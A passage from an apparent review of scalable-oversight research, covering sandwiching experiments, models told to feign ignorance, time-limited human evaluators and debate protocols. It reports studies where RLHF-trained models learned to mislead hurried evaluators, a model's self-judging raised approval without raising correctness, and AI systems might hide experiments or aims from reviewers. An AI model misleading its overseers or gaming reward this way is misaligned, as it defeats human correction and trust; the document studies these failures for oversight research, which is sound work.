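Most proprietary models did far better. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. All five still used facts that the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so their low scores did not come from refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse, reaching 35.8 points in one condition. In another condition, raising its reasoning setting cut its score from 26.0 to 3.0, although extra thinking helped few of the open models.

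These results are the best support for feigned ignorance, since they show that some current models can ignore a marked fact on request. But models that did so with one prompt did not always do so with another. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the information about the scene. Combining several prompt changes, while keeping the restriction in place, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. An experimenter who confirms that a judge ignores a fact in a short test prompt would therefore have to check again when the prompt contains a long debate.

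Removing the fact was more reliable. When Zhang replaced each hidden event with only what the character could observe, the open models' average leak across four kinds of scene fell from 61 points to zero. If the fact is in a document, the experimenter can therefore withhold the document instead of telling the model to act ignorant. Facts the model learned in training are harder to remove, because editing the prompt doesn't erase them.

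### Voice, facts and reasoning

Prompts easily change a model's voice and stated beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and it kept to the assigned identity in every reply they tested. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Prompting changed what the model asserted but had little effect on this estimate. The result is only suggestive because, as Sturgeon and colleagues note, probes may partly pick up how plausible a statement sounds. Still, if a judge says it knows nothing about a subject, that gives the experimenter little reason to believe it will reach its verdict without using what it knows.

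Control over which facts a model uses is less reliable, and it can be hard to see when a model draws on knowledge it was told to ignore. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". They told models to answer as someone who had never heard of the item. Two of the models, asked directly 96 times each, never claimed to know a real item. Yet five recent GPT and Gemini models rated real items with favourable records 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts. The effect is small, and some of it may come from the names, since people who had never heard of either item might also prefer the real one. But a rating is more like a judge's verdict than dialogue is, and no single rating would have revealed that the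 model was using what it knew.

A knowledge cutoff date is no easier to enforce. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions, instructing them to use only what was known before a given date. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done no better on events they had learned about in training than on later ones, but they still did better.

Instructions to reason less well have the least predictable effects. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied models that played primary-school pupils so that teachers could practise on them. Each pupil had set misconceptions, such as a faulty way of subtracting. The researchers took moments when GPT-5.3-chat had shown more ability than its pupil should have, and tested several models on them. In the subtraction scenario, GPT-5.3-chat broke its role again 62% of the time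 when it saw only the teacher's question, and between 70% and 90% of the time when it also saw the conversation. Debate experiments may be especially prone to this problem, because the judge reads a long exchange.

More capable models generally leaked less in these tests, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. Xu and colleagues started from cases that GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which makes that model look worse than the others and may explain part of the difference. The pupils' profiles were also far more detailed than an instruction to act like a fifth-grader. More reasoning effort slightly increased GPT-5.5's lapses in conversation, whereas it had made Claude Sonnet 5.5 much better at keeping a secret. An experimenter therefore can't use a model's size or thinking setting to predict how well it will imitate weak reasoning.

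Some researchers have stopped telling models to act ignorant. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict, as an outside observer, what a particular learner would answer. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the model's knowledge instead of relying on a prompt. Experimenters can also inject false beliefs into a model judge, which gives it specific errors to act on.

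All these studies test role-play. None tests a model that has been told to act ignorant and then judges a debate or grades a stronger model's answer, so applying their results to oversight is an inference. Leakage might be worse in a judge, because asking for the correct verdict conflicts with asking for ignorance. It might also be milder, because a judge can be told to rely only on the transcript, and some proprietary models follow such restrictions. If a judge does leak, a protocol may seem to have helped a supposed novice that already knew the answer. Scoring the judge on direct answers would reveal the most obvious cases, such as a supposed kindergartener who gets 85% of exam questions right, but would miss a judge that scores as low as a novice while making different mistakes.

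## Using people with little expertise or little time

An experimenter can recruit people who have never learned the subject and who, unlike a capable model, don't have to pretend to be ignorant. The experimenter can also give people who could do the task too little time for it. Recruiting novices lowers both I and R in A(I, R, T), because experts have learned facts and practised reasoning with them. A deadline lowers only T. A novice and a hurried expert may get the same score, but an extra hour would help the expert much more. For example, the non-experts who tried GPQA scored far below the experts even with half an hour and access to the web.

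### Exam questions and a five-minute limit

Bowman and colleagues studied lack of expertise on one task and lack of time on another. Their exam questions came from MMLU and often needed specialised knowledge. Their reading questions came from QuALITY, and people had five minutes for a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On both tasks, people could get help from a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes. For the reading questions, the assistant had the whole story in its context.

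Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without any help. The researchers left out the best performer on each task because sandwiching requires overseers who lack something the model has.

| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering at once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
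| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined vote, alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people's combined vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (MMLU) or unhurried readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored higher than either people or the model alone. The assistant made up for lack of time better than for lack of expertise. With votes combined, it closed 36 of the 43.5 points between hurried and unhurried readers on QuALITY, but only 12 of the 24 points between non-experts and experts on MMLU. This comparison is rough, because the MMLU expert score is a guess by the test's creators and only four people's answers count for each task.

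The difference may come from whether participants could check the assistant's claims. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation and looked for it in the story, or searched the story for a distinctive term the assistant had mentioned. On MMLU, they had no text to search. They learned to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, but they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

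The participants' confidence fits this explanation. Calibration error is the average gap between how sure people are and how often they are right. With the assistant's help, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. A hurried reader can check some of the assistant's help against the story, while a novice may have nothing to check it against.

Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants. One scored 89% on QuALITY without help, despite the five-minute limit, and the other scored 84% on MMLU. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they judged one to be an unusually fast reader and the other unusually good at trivia. A five-minute limit does not constrain a very fast reader much, so experimenters who set a deadline need to measure how much it lowers each person's score.

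The MMLU result is weaker evidence about oversight than it appears in the table, because the model was not clearly better than the people it was helping. The model and the people each scored 57.2% alone, and four people voting together matched the model's best score. The gain probably came from combining two equally capable parties who knew different things. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, and when Jones and colleagues withheld that kind of feedback, people could no longer tell a reliable assistant from one that was always wrong.

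### Three minutes to judge a trained model

The assistant in that experiment was not learning from its users' verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model to win approval affects hurried evaluators. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a QuALITY question was right. They could see the story, the model's chosen answer and its argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They had the skills for the task, so their main handicap was time.

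The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, one reward model predicted verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from judges of arguments, and another predicted which answers Chatbot Arena users would prefer. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues found that this last substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

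Training raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

| Task and training reward | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
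| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. The trained model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and its arguments no longer drifted from one answer to the other. Its programs were harder to read because they used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model did improve at the tasks, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. The damage therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

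Wen and colleagues also checked whether people had tried less hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. This is good evidence against laziness, but it does not rule out a lack of time, because the readers might well have used more than three minutes if they had been allowed to.

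On the reading task, more time would probably have removed most of the effect. The answer key comes from people who read the whole story with no time limit, so a reader with enough time can reach the right answer without relying on the model's argument. But reading the story takes five to ten times as long as the evaluators had, so a developer with thousands of outputs to check would be tempted to set a deadline.

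It is harder to predict what more time would do for the programmers. The programming benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit. One wrong program passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. With another hour, that evaluator might have written a test that exposed the fault, or just ten more easy ones, because thinking of an input that breaks a program takes skill. Giving some evaluators an hour would have shown whether they lacked time or skill, but Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator ten minutes and did not compare more and less able ones.

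The researchers also screened the evaluators. They dismissed 10 of the 45 readers they first hired, mainly for agreeing with the model too readily, and half of the 20 programmers, for cheating or carelessness. Unscreened evaluators might be easier to mislead. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would become.

### What a deadline does to people's use of advice

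Evaluators who run out of time have to decide whether to trust the system they are judging. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how a deadline affects that decision. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a short set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Everything they needed was on the screen, and the simple puzzles required no special training, so a deadline on this task creates a gap that is almost purely one of time.

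Swaroop and colleagues showed some participants an AI recommendation, with an explanation, before they made their own choice. Others saw it only after making a first choice, some got no advice, and some got a mixture of all three arrangements. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than people in the other groups and more often followed it when it was wrong. The researchers did not find this difference among people without a deadline.

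An earlier experiment with 159 people switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under time pressure mostly kept working the same way after it ended. This complicates restoration tests, because a judge who gets her time back may keep the shortcuts she learned when she was rushed. Comparing separate groups of people, as the larger experiment did, is safer.

People can also give a task too little attention when they have no deadline. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong, and participants could check each figure against the table from the report. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to supply the right ones.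 Those who had to supply corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Both groups had the same information and needed the same skill to spot an error, so the likely cause is that people avoided the extra effort.

A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. An experimenter therefore can't assume that paying for accuracy gives a judge back her attention.

Other evidence suggests that some errors remain even when people have enough time or spend more of it. Swaroop and colleagues cite research on clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong than on cases where it was right, but were still less accurate on them. People may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The wrong recommendations may also have been on the hardest cases. The study by Saunders and colleagues may be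 another example, since its reviewers missed many errors in summaries despite having unlimited time. Neither result rules out a time gap.

### Ten topics that people know little about

Carro and colleagues limited people's knowledge rather than their time. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, 3D bioprinting and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement per pair. One pair about supersonic aircraft concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

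Participants recruited online first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then picked one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Participants could probably have settled most of the questions with a few minutes of searching online, so their main handicap was a lack of knowledge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions did not require multi-step reasoning.

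The experiment produced 507 human decisions, but the headline rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way, so the debate seems to have helped. However, 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing.

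The group's starting accuracy was also unusually low. People in the study's other four conditions started between 50% and 52%. Two of those groups also answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and then discussed it. Adding them to this group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the published 16.

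Consultancy did not make people more accurate. Eighty people questioned a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that argued for one statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than after a debate (58 to 68). A developer who asked these people whether the consultant had been useful would have got a misleading answer.

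Prior beliefs made a large difference. Among people who began by believing the false general claim, accuracy on the specific statement rose from 20.0% before reading a debate to 44.4% after, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began by believing the true one. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. A few more facts may not be enough for a judge who first has to give up a belief that conflicts with them.

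Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learn from one debate helps them answer a related question. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group but, again, not clearly better than guessing.

### Models that started ahead

According to the study's title, people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. "Weaker" here means weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, but all the models had far more knowledge of these questions than the people did before any debate began.

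| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant.

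A judge that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most 7 points, while one that starts at 41% can gain 59. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of a judge's errors that debate removed. Debate removed about 28% of people's errors, about 37% of GPT-5.2's and about 43% of Gemini 3 Flash's, although Gemini made so few errors that its improvement could be chance. By this measure, some models gained at least as much from debate as people did. The choice of measure matters because people mostly lacked the facts, while the larger models mostly had them already.

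Carro and colleagues themselves suggest a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and helps less when it has to change an existing belief. If they are right, the result reflects knowledge gaps, and a model with the same gap as a person might benefit too. Khan and colleagues' model judges, which could not see the story, benefited from debate.

The three small models are a fairer test because they had more room to improve. All three got worse, largely because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. If the true argument had always come first, debate would have appeared to improve Llama's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for either position when the researchers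 tested it with an assigned belief. The small models' results are therefore mostly evidence of an order bias unrelated to facts, reasoning or time.

The researchers assigned beliefs to the larger models to bring their accuracy before debate closer to people's. A prompt told each model to believe either the true or the false general claim about a topic, and to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. This lowered the models' average accuracy before debate to between 50% and 54%, about the same as people's.

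The results varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains are statistically significant and about as large as the gain among the 324 people. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed overall, but for some of them this was because opposite changes largely cancelled out. Debate pushed GPT-5.2 further towards whatever the prompt told it to believe, so it improved from 86.4% to 99.5% when that belief was true but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false.

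A model assigned a false belief still has access to the facts, which is a weakness of all feigned ignorance. If it keeps to the false statement after a debate, the honest side may have been unconvincing, or the model may be following its prompt. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have pushed the models in both directions. Assigned beliefs were also more rigid than human ones, since a person who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist may still have heard of Concorde. Before the debate, the models' answers to specific questions matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

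With the small models, the researchers also tried a method that does not depend on a prompt. They adjusted a model's internal activity as it ran to keep it close to a persona that would probably believe the false claim, such as someone afraid of flying. On its own, this hardly changed the beliefs of Llama and Qwen. It did affect Gemma, but also made it less accurate when the persona was a scientist or engineer who ought to know the truth. The method seems to have damaged the model's general knowledge instead of removing one belief.

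Neither half of the title is well supported. People gained from debate, but by less than the headline figure, and two of the five larger models gained about as much as people did when they started from a similar score. The study does show that a researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have wrongly concluded that debate is useless to people on these questions.

### Trust, confidence and boredom

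People differ in ways that affect their verdicts even when they know the same facts. In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues measured participants' attitudes towards AI a week before the task. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. Sceptical people caught more errors than people who favoured automation. Swaroop and colleagues likewise found that people who followed bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second half. Only the people less inclined to follow bad advice did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

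These differences make small samples risky. With four people per task, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, replacing one sceptic with someone who trusts AI could noticeably change the result. An experimenter can measure trust beforehand, as Beck and colleagues did, and check that the groups are similar. It would also help to know how much the eventual overseers are likely to trust AI, since a professional who uses the same system every day may rely on it more than someone recruited online.

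People's confidence also changes differently from a model's. A lone consultant made people much surer of their answers, but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence, from 85 to 81. Discussion also made people surer. In one condition, Carro and colleagues let small groups talk after reading a debate, and average confidence rose from 66 to 71 while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

After a debate, people who were more confident were still more likely to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were correct about 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample. The models with an assigned false belief were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A protocol that acts only on confident verdicts might therefore work with human judges but fail with these models.

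Boredom can distort an experiment that uses people. Bowman and colleagues had everyone finish the 100 questions with the assistant before starting the 100 without it. They reasoned that any practice effect would raise the unaided scores and so make the assistant look less useful than it was. But Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI became more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. If that happened here, it lowered the unaided scores and made the assistant look more useful. Having half the participants start without the assistant would have shown which effect was larger. This precaution is unnecessary with a model judge, because the experimenter can start it afresh for every question.

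## Which gap matters most when the AI is better than experts

In most of these experiments, someone else could have judged better. A reader with no time limit could answer the QuALITY questions, and chemists could answer chemistry questions that physicists could not. When an AI system is better than every expert, even the best chemist in the world becomes the weak overseer. She still knows a great deal and may have weeks to spend on one question, so it isn't obvious which of the three gaps would cause most of her mistakes, and there is a good case for each.

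### When an overseer cannot follow a step

The case for weak reasoning as the most important gap is that money can buy facts and time. A developer can give the chemist all the system's data and hire twenty colleagues to share the work, but neither helps if the system's argument depends on a step that no chemist can follow. She then has to trust the system, and she will be no better able to judge its next answer. Casper and colleagues similarly classed the difficulty of the task as a fundamental limit of RLHF. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, add that a method for making superhuman AI safe might rest on concepts unfamiliar to people, or on patterns that a model learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers might then have no way to spot an error in it.

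Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a case where a plausible answer is easier to find than to check. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school maths problems in a format that left little room for working. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it on those judgements. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

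The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A Llama model approved 48% of the wrong answers before the training and 57% after, and a larger Qwen model went from 57% to 77%. Even when three models from different developers all had to agree, they approved 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou concludes that a judge without an answer key scores an answer on how plausible it looks.

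The fooled judge could do the maths, so this is weaker evidence for the reasoning gap than it looks. Working alone, the judge solved 93% of the problems. When Zhou told it to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure, it still approved 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it approved only 1.2% of them, although the proposed answer was still in view. The judge had the facts and the skill but failed because the proposed answer influenced its own work, which is closer to a failure of attention than to a lack of ability. Room to reason may also have mattered in a replication with a Gemma model. There, the judge that scored a proposed answer could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem without seeing one had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048.

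We can learn more about superhuman systems from the remedy than from the failure. A judge who commits to an answer first, and accepts only an exact match, approves a wrong answer only if she makes the same mistake herself. If she correctly solves a share s of the problems the other model got wrong, she can approve at most 1 − s of its wrong answers. That limit is 7% for a judge who solves 93% of these problems, but 95% for a judge who solves 5%, which guarantees almost nothing. The weaker judge would also reject most of the right answers, because she would seldom find them herself.

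Zhou's programming experiment shows the start of this problem. Each judge picked programs from a pool of 16 per problem, and Zhou compared how often the judge approved its picks with how often those picks passed hidden tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the difference fell from 38 percentage points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference rose from 59 points to 64. Solving the problem independently protects a judge that can solve it, but a human overseeing a superhuman system often can't solve the problem.

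### More work than people can check

Anyone who reviews AI output today might consider lack of time the most important gap. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that solved, or made substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. The accompanying manuscript was 249 pages long, according to Quartz (2026). Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem. At $100 an hour, the same amount would pay for two hours of a mathematician's time, which is too little to referee a research proof.

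The same thing is happening in software, where The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the AI developer Anthropic. Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers of AI-generated research will feel pressure to work quickly and will miss more mistakes as a result.

Mathematical work on debate, however, suggests that a judge may need very little time if two systems help her find the right place to look. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the two systems, claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when the true figure is 78,498. A judge who took a minute to test each number would need nearly two years of working nonstop to check Alice's claim.

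Alice must also say how many of the primes lie below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, that commits her to 36,962 in the upper half, two too many. Her opponent Bob challenges that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until, after 20 splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to do some addition and test whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million.

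This procedure saves time, but splitting an argument can also help with weak reasoning. A judge who could never have found a proof, or kept all of it in mind, may still be able to follow each line. Once someone has broken the proof into lines she can follow, she could check all of it given enough hours, so her reasoning gap has become a time gap. Debate then reduces the time she needs by directing her to the disputed line.

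Irving and colleagues allowed their debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption. It treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, and counts how often the judge has to consult it. One system writes out its reasoning, the other challenges a step, and the judge consults a person about that step.

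They prove that the number of human judgements can stay fixed however long the argument is. The honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. Their example is a model that drafts a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would judge a small, fixed number of sentences instead of reading the whole contract. The method only works if the model can write out an argument so complete that people could, in principle, have checked every step.

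Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count something even smaller, the bits that a judge has to read. Imagine a calculation carried out by a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, the output Alice claimed for it and its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, she reads

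log₂(m) + 3 bits,

which is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. For a question of n bits, the number she has to read grows only as fast as log n for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. She can't do better than log n if the answer depends on every bit of the question.

In theory, then, time is the easiest of the three gaps to close. But the calculation again assumes that the debaters have unlimited power, and the judge in it rules on a logic gate, which is far easier to judge than a clause in a contract.

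### Flaws that nobody can find

These protocols rely on Bob to find the faulty step, and sometimes he can't. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number has factors but not what they are. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on how hard that is.

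This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it has a flaw but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments where people debated physics problems. The experimenters thought a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

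Here the judge has all the facts and can follow every step, so splitting the argument into steps has turned her reasoning gap into a time gap. But checking them all may take far more time than anyone has. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 of them at random will miss the error 98% of the time. She can't distrust every argument that is long and hard to refute, because many correct ones are too.

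The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring the whole argument to be written out, which takes a great deal of work. The 2025 protocol, called prover-estimator debate, changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If she is right about the direction of his error, she earns points in proportion to its size. A person judges only the last claim.

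In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob could say that one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so whichever claim she picks, Bob will probably be wrong by only 10 percentage points, and by about 1 point if she repeats the trick at the next level. She therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with effort comparable to Alice's if she splits each claim into only a few parts. His effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, the number in the example.

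The protocol is also demanding for honest provers, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, the 2025 paper's term for one that small doubts don't overturn. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are arranged.

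For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

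An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With two levels, that is 1/64 for the drug studies and one in a million for the proof, which would be a very weak training signal. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence better than long chains of deduction. It rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but developers would lose some right answers.

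Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to using two debaters. Debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and developers may be unable to guarantee either condition. They show that a judge can check a single system if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change.

Spot checks are worthwhile when an argument can tolerate some wrong judgements. If an argument fails only when more than 5% of its judgements are wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error in a failed argument. The actual protocol must also confirm that the system asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind works for every computation. Their solution, like prover-estimator debate, therefore works poorly when a conclusion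 depends on a single delicate step.

### Facts that only the system has

Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. This example illustrates the argument that the knowledge gap matters most. An AI system may have run experiments that no person saw, noticed a pattern that no textbook describes, or acquired aims that it doesn't disclose. Even a judge with perfect reasoning and unlimited time couldn't recover these facts from a report that leaves them out.

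Selective reporting shows how serious missing facts can be. Suppose a system runs 40 experiments on a worthless method, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. It has about an 87% chance of getting at least one success. If it reports only one success, the reviewer may check every line of the analysis and find nothing wrong, because she doesn't know about the other 39 experiments.

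A developer can fix this problem by automatically recording every run in a log that the system can't edit. Somebody still has to read the log, so the knowledge gap becomes a time gap, but a second system could direct the reviewer to the relevant entries. Checking a discovery about the natural world takes more work. Another laboratory may have to repeat the experiment, which can take months, but the missing fact can still be obtained.

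Researchers can't establish an AI's intentions by looking them up in a log, however. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it isn't safe to test an advanced system by putting it in a position to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. People then have to infer the AI's intentions from this evidence, so a missing fact becomes a problem of reasoning. A second AI debater would help only if it knew something about the first one's intentions and could show the judge evidence for it.

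The hidden-story experiments cover the easiest kind of missing fact, one that a trusted text contains and a debater can quote. Kenton and colleagues called for experiments on gaps other than missing information, but experiments on missing information that no document supplies are equally justified.

### Questions that divide the experts

The protocols for saving a judge's time assume that a person will answer a small enough question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt this holds for much of the research AI systems may soon do. They imagine AI agents that study whether the next generation of AI is safe to use. People would review the agents' papers and combine them into an overall estimate of the risk.

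Part of that job is deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the real system. Two good researchers with the same training and a free month to study the same paper could still disagree. Splitting the question into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they are in this field.

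Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in five. In the usual form of debate, a conclusion follows from its parts by deduction, so nobody has to estimate how much the errors overlap. A safety assessment does require that estimate, so a judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

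Expert disagreement fits the definitions already given, so it isn't a fourth gap. If the AI system can work out the right answer, the experts have a reasoning gap. If the system is also guessing, it has no advantage over them, and no oversight method can extract an answer it doesn't have. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which case applies.

Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether as a historical example. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through this invisible medium, although they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley tested it in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. On this account, the physicists first lacked a fact, then had it for 18 years before Einstein supplied the reasoning that made sense of it.

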